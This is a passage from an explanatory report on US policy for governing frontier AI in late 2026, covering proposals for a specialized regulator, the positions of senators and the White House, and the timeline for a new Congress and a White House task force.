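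But people can accept the FAA's narrow role partly because other agencies deal with employment. Nobody has an equivalent role for many of the harms of automation. Governments could keep the frontier body specialized and still meet the concern that Nguyen and colleagues raise if they made a council or commission responsible for the other harms at the same time. Creating only the frontier body might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which would be valuable, but it would not answer the objection that broader institutions are needed.

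### Where Congress stood in late November 2026

Congress had created none of the proposed federal bodies by late November 2026, though senators had proposed at least two strong versions. In September, according to Gadinis, Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted an office that could block a model's release. Thune's position differed noticeably from that of the White House, which had advised Congress in March not to create any new body to make rules for AI.

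On November 13, after the elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted much stricter regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono, who favours limited regulation, thinks this could produce a modest law that both sides accept.

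Bills that the old Congress leaves unfinished lapse when the new one meets in January 2027. The White House task force has 120 days, until about mid-February, to do its work. The accord's signatories left room for future "laws or regulations", as Basu notes, but did not say what would make them necessary.
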